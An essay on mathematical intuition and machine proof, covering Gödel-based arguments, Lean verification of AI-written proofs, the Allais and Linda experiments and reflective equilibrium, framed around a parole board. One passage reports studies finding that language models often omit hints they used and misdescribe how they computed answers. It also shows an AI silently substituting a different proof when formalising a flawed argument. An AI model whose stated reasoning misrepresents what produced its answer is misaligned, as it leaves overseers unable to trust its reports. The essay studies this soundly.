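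Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice openly in 1904, and several leading French mathematicians objected that nobody could say how to make the choices. Zermelo answered in 1908 that mathematicians had been relying on the principle for years without noticing, which suggested that they found it evident and couldn't do without it. But some of its consequences are unwelcome. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the first. Most mathematicians attributed this result to the strangeness of the pieces, which are too irregular to have a volume, and kept the axiom.

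Mathematicians could not have used a proof from the other standard axioms of set theory to decide whether to accept the axiom of choice. Gödel showed in 1938 that those axioms, if consistent, do not refute choice, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they do not prove it either. So mathematicians had to make a reasoned judgement about whether the axiom's evidence and usefulness outweighed the oddity of its implication that one ball can be divided and reassembled into two balls of the same size.

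### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Alan Turing asked how much of this kind of judgement mathematics needs. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. By intuition he meant spontaneous judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning, which he said are often but not always right. Ingenuity is arranging propositions so that each intuitive step is too small to doubt seriously.

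A formal system fixes in advance which small steps are allowed. A mathematician working inside one still needs ingenuity to find a proof, but in principle she could do without that as well. A machine could list every possible derivation, one after another, until the theorem turned up, so that patience would replace ingenuity. (For any interesting theorem the wait would be absurdly long.)

Turing then tried to overcome the limit Gödel had found. If F can't prove its own consistency, one can add "F is consistent" as a new axiom, do the same for the enlarged system, and continue past any finite number of additions. The resulting systems prove much more than F does. The method needs intuition only to judge which ways of continuing the series are legitimate, but Turing showed that no mechanical test can make that judgement in every case.

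### Does Gödel's theorem put people above machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that it does in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The machine's output matches a formal system F, which has a Gödel statement G that F can't prove.
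3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can prove something the machine can't, and the supposition was wrong.

Hilary Putnam had already identified the problem with step 3 in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may have good grounds for thinking so when F is ordinary arithmetic. But here F has to match everything she can prove by any means, so it might be enormously complicated, and she may have no idea what its axioms are.

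Competent people have been wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. The second volume of his work was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would prove anything. This describes people fairly, but correcting the contradictions one has found doesn't show that no others remain. A machine could also correct itself. Turing told an audience in London in 1947 that a machine which must be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that Gödel's theorem does not rule out intelligence in a machine that may make mistakes.

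In his 1994 version, Penrose tries to avoid having to know what F is. The mathematician assumes that she is F and that her methods of proof are sound, and she derives a contradiction. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty about her own soundness and would arise whether or not she is a machine.

A weaker conclusion still holds. As Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967, a person might be a machine of this kind and yet be unable to know which one she is. Gödel himself claimed in a 1951 lecture only that either the human mind surpasses every machine at mathematics or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody can solve. He hoped the first was true but didn't claim to have proved it. A board member therefore can't cite Gödel to show that her judgement exceeds any computer's. The official can't cite him either, since the theorems apply as much to a consistent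 machine's proofs as to a person's.

### A proof too long to read

The dispute about trusting computers in mathematics began with map colouring. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

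In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof that four colours are enough for any map. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and argued that this map must contain at least one of them. In more than a thousand hours of computing, a computer then checked that any map needing five colours and containing one of these arrangements would lead to a smaller map that also needs five. There is therefore no smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five.

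Nobody could check the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that they had brought experiment into mathematics. He thought theirs was the first theorem that people believed partly because of a computer's output, rather than by reasoning alone.

Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what a person needs to receive an argument from what justifies her in believing it. She needs eyes to read a proof, but the proof has no premises about her eyes. She also relies on memory to follow any proof longer than a few lines. Burge held that she can similarly be entitled to accept what another person or a computer presents to her without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable, as long as she has no particular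 reason for doubt.

I find nothing in Burge's view that would have helped a mathematician who had a reason for doubt, such as a suspected bug. The practical remedy for such doubt was better checking.

Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997, which still used a computer to check 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof that covered both the human and the computer parts, and a program called Coq checked every step. Anyone who had doubted Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs now needed to trust only Coq, a general proof checker that other people were using and testing on different problems.

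### What Lean certifies

Lean is a checker of the same kind. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes it as a programming language and proof assistant with a small trusted kernel, the part that does the checking. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof. Lean doesn't need to know where it came from.
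3. Lean expands the proof into a completely explicit expression, and the kernel checks that each part of it obeys the rules.
4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof used, which exposes any assumption the author slipped in and any gap marked with the keyword "sorry".

If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. People still have to judge the axioms, the kernel and the statement.

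unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems in the Riemann Hypothesis proof depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice. A mathematician who rejects choice need not reject the result on that account, because Gödel's 1938 work implies that anything standard set theory proves about whole numbers with choice can also be proved without it, and the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers.

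Kernels can have bugs. Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one in Lean that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to rule out false proofs. For this reason, several checkers written by different people in different programming languages went through Alpöge's proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have a mathematical guarantee against letting a false proof through, though only "relative to set theory". We should expect this qualification from Gödel's second theorem, because such a guarantee implies that Lean's logic is consistent and so has to assume something that the logic can't prove if it is consistent.

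It is often harder to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but someone who forgets them can prove a statement that doesn't mean what she thinks. This was less of a risk for Alpöge's proof, because experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

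People still disagree about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, even though the code is public. In October 2026, the company claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues that the Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. He is one party to a heated argument and may be wrong. To find out, somebody has to compare the formal theorem with the official description, because rerunning the checker wouldn't show whether they match.

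Checking also does little to explain a result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge admitting that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. But a checker can help people towards understanding. A presentation from Lean (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in finding a way through the proof's "thick jungle".

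### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results and produced largely by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Xena Project found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

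OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

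A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors, but the Xena Project's post cautions against accepting manuscripts just because they come with Lean code and suspecting the rest. Lean code from an AI is an important signal only after people have tested whether it compiles, whether it proves the right statement and whether independent checkers accept it. In many cases, including this release, nobody had run these tests systematically by mid-November.

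The manuscripts without Lean code also have some value. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified.

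One of the more striking claims is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, described the proof in late November as still unverified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and that this put everything in a very strange position. He is using a conclusion that he can't yet check, which is close to what people would do if they accepted a deference argument.

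Another manuscript concerns the zeros of the zeta function. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it claims that no zeros have real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis is stronger, placing all the relevant zeros at real part 1/2. So if Alpöge's proof is right, the manuscript's conclusion is true even if its own argument fails.

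It's also impossible to work out from the release how often the model is right, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. Sutherland has asked it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve as well. If a company showed a parole board only the system's successful forecasts, the board would want to see the failed ones too.

### When the paper and the code differ

Even a correct Lean proof may fail to support the paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this first with some school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more, and they gave a chatbot this argument for it:

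p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative, so p(x) ≥ 0

The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct version is:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Here the square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1, since x is at least −1. When asked to turn the bad argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a good proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

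They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a prize problem about these equations, and it published a paper with Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, but the nearest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds.

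Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check its proof by hand.

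### "Machines are formal, humans are intuitive"

Both sides of the deference debate use this slogan, one to make machines seem rigorous and the other to make people seem wise. It doesn't fit the machines in the Riemann case, where Lean's kernel and Claude did very different jobs.

The kernel follows explicit rules of inference that its programmers wrote down. Claude is a language model, a network of numbers adjusted by training on a vast quantity of text and many practice problems, and nobody wrote a rule telling it which step to try next in a proof. The network is also a program that carries out exact arithmetic, but the rules for multiplying its numbers aren't rules for getting from premises to a conclusion. A model's ability to find a promising step is more like a chess master's trained judgement than like the kernel's rule-following. People can also reason formally, and a clerk who checks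 a derivation line by line is doing the kernel's job.

Language models write out their reasoning, often at length, and this can look like a proof of the answer that follows. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. A model that switched to the hinted answer had evidently used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

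Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues, traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives the right answer, but it wasn't the one the model had used.

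Written reasoning may still play a part in how a model reaches its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) compared what models wrote with their internal activity. On easy questions that called mostly for recall, the researchers could often detect the final answer in the internal activity well before the written reasoning revealed it. On harder questions, the written reasoning tracked the model's internal progress more closely. This makes sense, because a model that needs to write out the steps to solve a problem must make some use of them.

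People misreport their reasons too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. A board member who says a prisoner's work record swayed her may also be mistaken.

A complete formal proof is valid however its author came by it, but how a forecast was reached matters a good deal. If the parole system is a language model that gives "no stable employment" as its reason, the board can test that explanation by changing other details in the file, such as the prisoner's home district, and checking whether the forecast changes while the stated reason stays the same.

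If the system is a fixed formula, formal proof could be of some use to the board. De Moura reports that an AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Someone could similarly prove that the parole software calculates every prisoner's score exactly as the formula specifies. The board would still need court records to find out whether prisoners with high scores reoffend.

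## Deciding when an intuition may stand against a principle

Suppose the court records favour the system, but a board member still feels it would be wrong to keep the prisoner in jail because of its forecast. The official may tell her that rational people overrule such feelings. In his view, being rational means following logic, the laws of probability and expected utility theory, and a feeling that conflicts with them is a mistake, however strong.

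Some feelings do deserve that treatment, because psychologists have found that most people make certain judgements that can't be right. But the people who proposed these standards also relied partly on what seemed right to them. A standard's authority over the member's feeling depends on what else supports the standard.

### What supports the standards

Logic has the firmest support of the three, since a valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The laws of probability are supported by an argument about betting, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces to Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy in the 1920s. Suppose a board member is 60 per cent confident that the prisoner will reoffend and also 60 per cent confident that he won't. She should then think £60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if he reoffends, and also for one that pays £100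 if he doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £120 and gets back £100 whatever he does. Even if she refuses to gamble, she is still valuing a guaranteed £100 at £120. Anyone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability will think some set of bets is fair even though it guarantees a loss.

Expected utility is a standard for judging choices. A person's utility for an outcome is a number representing how much she wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if she were maximising this sum. So the theory is as secure as its axioms, which people defend much as mathematicians defend theirs, by citing the evidence for them and their usefulness.

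In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin (2019) quotes the American statistician Leonard Savage telling a conference in Paris in May 1952 that his axioms were principles "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". During a lunch break at that conference, the French economist Maurice Allais got Savage to violate one of these axioms.

### The Allais choices

Allais published the best-known version of his problem in 1953. There are two choices, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

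| Option | Chances |
|---|---|
| 1A | 100 for certain |
| 1B | 500 with probability 0.10; 100 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
| 2A | 100 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 |
| 2B | 500 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

Many people take 1A, because they would rather have a certain fortune than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also take 2B, because nothing is certain in the second choice and a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize looks better. Each choice seems sensible, but no set of utilities allows both. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means:

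u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Take 0.89 u(100) from both sides:

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring 2B to 2A means:

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

Take 0.89 u(0) from both sides:

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

This is the reverse of the earlier result. Caution doesn't explain it, because under the theory people can be as cautious about money as they like by giving the second fortune much less utility than the first.

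The axiom at fault is independence. If you prefer one thing to another, you should also prefer a chance of the first to an equal chance of the second, provided that what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. The Big Questions' *the noble savage* (2010) gives the example of someone who prefers a dog to a cat, and who should therefore prefer an 11 per cent chance of a dog to an 11 per cent chance of a cat.

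To see the violation, let L be a lottery that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01, the four options become:

| Option | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | L | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | nothing |
| 2B | L | nothing |

Within each choice the last column is the same for both options. By independence, someone who prefers 1A to 1B must prefer 100 million to L, and someone who prefers 2B to 2A must prefer L to 100 million. (This treats a chance of a chance as equivalent to a single chance of the same size. A few theorists blame that assumption instead, but most blame independence.)

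Allais polled people in 1952 and later reported that 46 per cent had violated the theory. Mongin reports that between 27 and 61 per cent did so in experiments from 1968 to 1979, and that violators mostly chose 1A and 2B rather than 1B and 2A.

### Savage gave way and Allais did not

Savage at first chose 1A and 2B. He later said that he had reversed the second preference and so "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers (quoted in Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

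He changed his mind by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's prizes, his table would read:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | nothing | 500 | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | 500 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, the two options within each choice give the same result. So only the first eleven tickets can matter, and on those tickets the two choices are identical. Savage called the idea behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, it holds that a person comparing two acts should ignore the circumstances in which both have the same consequences.

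Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement. If 2B's ten winning tickets are instead numbered 91 to 100, every probability stays the same but the two choices no longer match. Mongin finds this objection decisive, but it seems weaker. Someone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities has to be indifferent between the two arrangements, so to escape Savage's argument she has to reject the sure-thing principle itself, not just prefer one arrangement.

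Allais rejected independence. He thought a rational person had to rank her options consistently, use known probabilities, and prefer an option that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some. These requirements don't imply independence. A prudent person may care about the whole spread of possible results, so she may value an 11 per cent chance of 100 million differently depending on whether the other 89 per cent also brings 100 million or brings nothing. In 1A the two chances together guarantee 100 million, but independence requires her to value each as if there were no guarantee.

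Counting regret as part of the outcome might reconcile the two men. Ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain fortune, so the zero in 1B isn't the same as the zero in 2B, and the contradiction disappears. But if people may always redescribe outcomes until their choices fit, no choice could violate the axiom, and the axiom would give no guidance.

Defenders of independence also argue that people who violate the axioms can become a "money pump", in the popular version of the argument described by the online essay *On The Independence Axiom*. Suppose a woman with Allais's preferences holds 2A in two stages. In the first stage she has an 89 per cent chance of leaving with nothing. If she gets through, she receives 100 million. Before the draw she pays a small fee to replace the 100 million with L, because she prefers 2B to 2A. If she then gets through the first stage, she can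 choose between L and a certain 100 million, and she pays again to get back the 100 million she gave up.

The economist Mark Machina rejected this kind of argument in 1989 because it assumes that when she reaches the second stage, she will choose as if she had never run the risk in the first. A person who remembers that risk and keeps to her plan pays only once. This is a fair answer, but it asks her to stick with L when a guaranteed fortune is available, and Allais would expect a prudent person to take the fortune at that point.

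### Asking people which they would give up

If an axiom is justified partly because people accept it on reflection, researchers can test whether they do. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed participants an argument against their choices and let them choose again. On the second choice, 17 of 29 followed Allais's pattern.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reported results closer to Savage's view. They paid participants to state which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries and showed them any conflicts. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms. But in *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the same data one axiom at a time. Participants seemed to regard some violations as mistakes, including circular preferences, but there was no evidence that they saw violations of independence this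 way. Bayle and colleagues suggest that participants may not have recognised violations of the more complicated axioms, so the result doesn't clearly support Allais.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered people axioms as "choice assistants" that would choose for them. One of the four axioms requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when a prize common to both is replaced by another common prize, which is how Allais's second choice differs from his first. Across all four axioms, about 70 per cent of the clearly classified violations were intentional, and intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for the common-prize axiom.

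What people choose doesn't settle what they should choose. But Shafer (1986) argued in *Savage Revisited* that Savage's case depends heavily on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. At the least, if someone defends an axiom by claiming that nobody who understood it would want to break it, people who understand it and still break it are evidence against that defense.

### The Linda experiment

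Amos Tversky also worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judgements that people soon stop defending. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One statement was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

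The second can't be more probable than the first. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so:

P(bank teller) = P(feminist bank teller) + P(bank teller who isn't a feminist)

The last term can't be negative, yet most people ranked the longer statement higher. Tversky and Kahneman then made the relation between the statements more and more obvious.

| Task | Participants | Share who made the error |
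|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements (students without statistics) | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements (doctoral students in decision science) | 32 | 85% |
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not" she is a feminist added to the shorter one | 75 | 57% |
| Pick one of the two to bet on, for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate both (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

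They argue that people answer by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does, even though it is less probable.

Perhaps participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading in a study of 103 doctors. The doctors ranked how likely different symptoms were in several cases, including a patient with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

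They also tried a game that avoids the word "probable". A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times, and the player wins $25 if her chosen sequence turns up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't appear unless the shorter one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence.

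The doctors' reaction when they learned of the error separates Linda from Allais. In a group discussion, 24 doctors did not try to defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The intuition conflicted with a rule they already accepted and didn't want to give up.

### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He held that standards of reasoning get their authority only from the considered intuitions of ordinary people. To describe people's underlying ability to reason, psychologists must start from the same intuitions, so the ability and the standards must agree. An experiment can show that people made a slip, as a tired speaker might make a grammatical mistake in her own language, or that they were never taught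 some mathematics. It may also show that the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

Cohen gave an example of the last kind. A patient has disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates B. Of every 100 people with one of these diseases, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test will indicate B for 19 of those with A and 4 of those with B, so the chance that this patient has B is 4/23, or about 17 per cent. Cohen thought the patient should still ask for the treatment for B, because he cares about his own case and not about how common the diseases are.

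If everyone followed his advice, 19 of the 23 patients whose test indicates B would get the wrong treatment, and each of them could have said that he cared only about his own case. If ordinary intuition leads to this result, the intuition needs correcting.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had attacked the starting point of Cohen's argument a year earlier. They pointed out that some people believe, even on reflection, that a number which hasn't come up for a long time is due to come up soon, and they cited a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught this. If considered intuitions were the only source of standards for good reasoning, this gambler's fallacy would be good reasoning for anyone who accepted it on reflection.

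Cohen was right that the standards need some support from what people find acceptable. But people find both general rules and particular answers acceptable, and the two can conflict, as they did for the doctors. An experiment can therefore show that someone is wrong by her own standards. If a parole board gets 40 forecasts in 100 wrong, it hardly matters whether Cohen would call the errors irrationality or slips.

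### Counting women like Linda

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defended people on other grounds. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he pointed out that on one respectable view, probabilities are frequencies in long series of cases. On that view, there is no such thing as the probability that Linda is a bank teller, so people's answers about her can't violate the laws of probability. With Ralph Hertwig, he later argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, such as "plausible", and that participants sensibly choose one that makes the description of Linda relevant.

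Gigerenzer also drew on an experiment by Klaus Fiedler (1988), who asked people to imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description and estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The share who made the error fell from 91 per cent to 22 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed in 1983 that questions about numbers of people reduced the error, and thought counting makes it easier to see that one group includes the other.

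The bets count against the view that wording explains the whole effect, since a person who bets on the longer statement can only reduce her chance of winning. In 2001 Kahneman and Hertwig ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and people still made some errors when the questions were about frequencies. But Gigerenzer was right that much of the error depends on wording. If a small change in wording reverses most people's answers, the board should use the version that makes the relevant facts easiest to see. Its members will probably reason better about "how many of 100 prisoners like this one" than about "the probability that he will reoffend".

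### Reflective equilibrium

When Savage's axiom conflicted with a particular choice, he changed the choice, while Allais changed the axiom. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that people justify rules of reasoning by making both kinds of change. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he admitted that this is circular, since the rules and the inferences people accept have to fit each other. He thought the circle was harmless, because this agreement is the only justification that either needs.

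John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. In outline it goes:

1. Collect judgements about particular cases, leaving out any that you made while frightened or upset, or when you stood to gain.
2. Look for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever you find less credible after considering both.
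4. Repeat this until they fit, and start again if a new case disturbs them.

The board could test the official's case this way. He might propose that prison should hold whoever is likely to commit a crime. But the state could then lock up a man for a high score even if he had never broken the law. Almost nobody accepts that, so the official narrows his principle to people already serving a sentence. The member who opposes him holds that nobody should be kept in prison for reasons no one can explain to them. But she has sometimes voted against release because a prisoner's remorse sounded rehearsed, though she couldn't say why it did. She has to disown those votes or weaken her principle.

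Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that fitting beliefs together doesn't help if they had no credibility to begin with. Suppose all the members of a board distrust men from a certain district. They adopt the principle that a man's background indicates his character, find that it fits all their past votes except one favourable one, and discard that vote. They have reached an equilibrium, but only by making their prejudice more consistent.

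Rawls and Norman Daniels answered that people should also consider rival principles and known facts about the world, including where their judgements came from. This method, called wide reflective equilibrium, would expose the board's prejudice if court records showed that men from the district reoffend no more than others. It protects less against prejudices about what people deserve, because records of later crimes cannot contradict them. The method also depends on someone raising cases that challenge the group's judgements, which is a reason to include people who disagree.

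### Whether intuitions are evidence

Reflective equilibrium gives intuitions some weight from the start, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. George Bealer thought it should. He held that an intuition is a distinct kind of experience in which something seems true, whether or not one believes it. The claim that every condition picks out a set still seems true even to someone who has followed Russell's proof that it leads to a contradiction, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Bealer argued that anyone who refuses to count intuitions as evidence undermines their own position, because our views about what counts as evidence depend on intuitions about cases.

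Michael Huemer argues in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that if something seems true to you, and you have no grounds for doubting it, you have some justification for believing it. He thinks rejecting this principle would also undermine perception and memory, which we trust because of how things seem.

The difficulty is that how things seem to someone can depend on a belief she has no good reason to hold. Susanna Siegel describes a woman who already believes, for no good reason, that her friend is angry, and so sees anger in his face. It would be strange if his face now gave her a reason to believe it. In the same way, a board member who expects a prisoner to be dangerous may see his manner as threatening. Huemer can say that such a person loses her justification once she learns where the impression came from, but until then she cannot tell it from a good one.

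Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich raised a more general doubt in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob is unaware that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students were asked whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Most philosophers have answered that he only believes it since Edmund Gettier published similar cases in 1963, and about three-quarters of the Western students agreed. But more than half of the East Asian students, and about three in five of those with South Asian backgrounds, said that he knows. If intuitions about knowledge vary with upbringing, it is hard to see why Western philosophers' intuitions should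 count as evidence about knowledge.

But each of the two Asian groups had only 23 students, and when Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015) and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan (2015) repeated the car case, neither study found the difference. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Edouard Machery and colleagues, including Stich, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended to deny knowledge in such cases.

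That removed the most striking evidence for the challenge, but not all of it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about them, at least as much as it affected other people's. Training didn't protect them. (Whether long practice improves forecasts is another question, and one that records can answer.)

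Herman Cappelen thinks the whole dispute rests on a false picture of philosophy. In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), he examines famous thought experiments and finds that the philosophers who proposed them usually argue for their verdicts instead of appealing to how things seem. He thinks philosophers who write "intuitively" are often just hedging. His critics reply that the arguments have premises, and that the only support for some of these is that they seem true. The board can still learn from him. A member who says "it just seems wrong" should try to say what makes it wrong, because her colleagues can examine a reason more easily than a feeling.

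### Four questions about an intuition

A person whose intuition conflicts with a principle can ask:

1. If the intuition were false, what would explain my having it? Linda's resemblance to a feminist fully explains why the longer statement seems more probable, and it would do so whether or not the statement was more probable.
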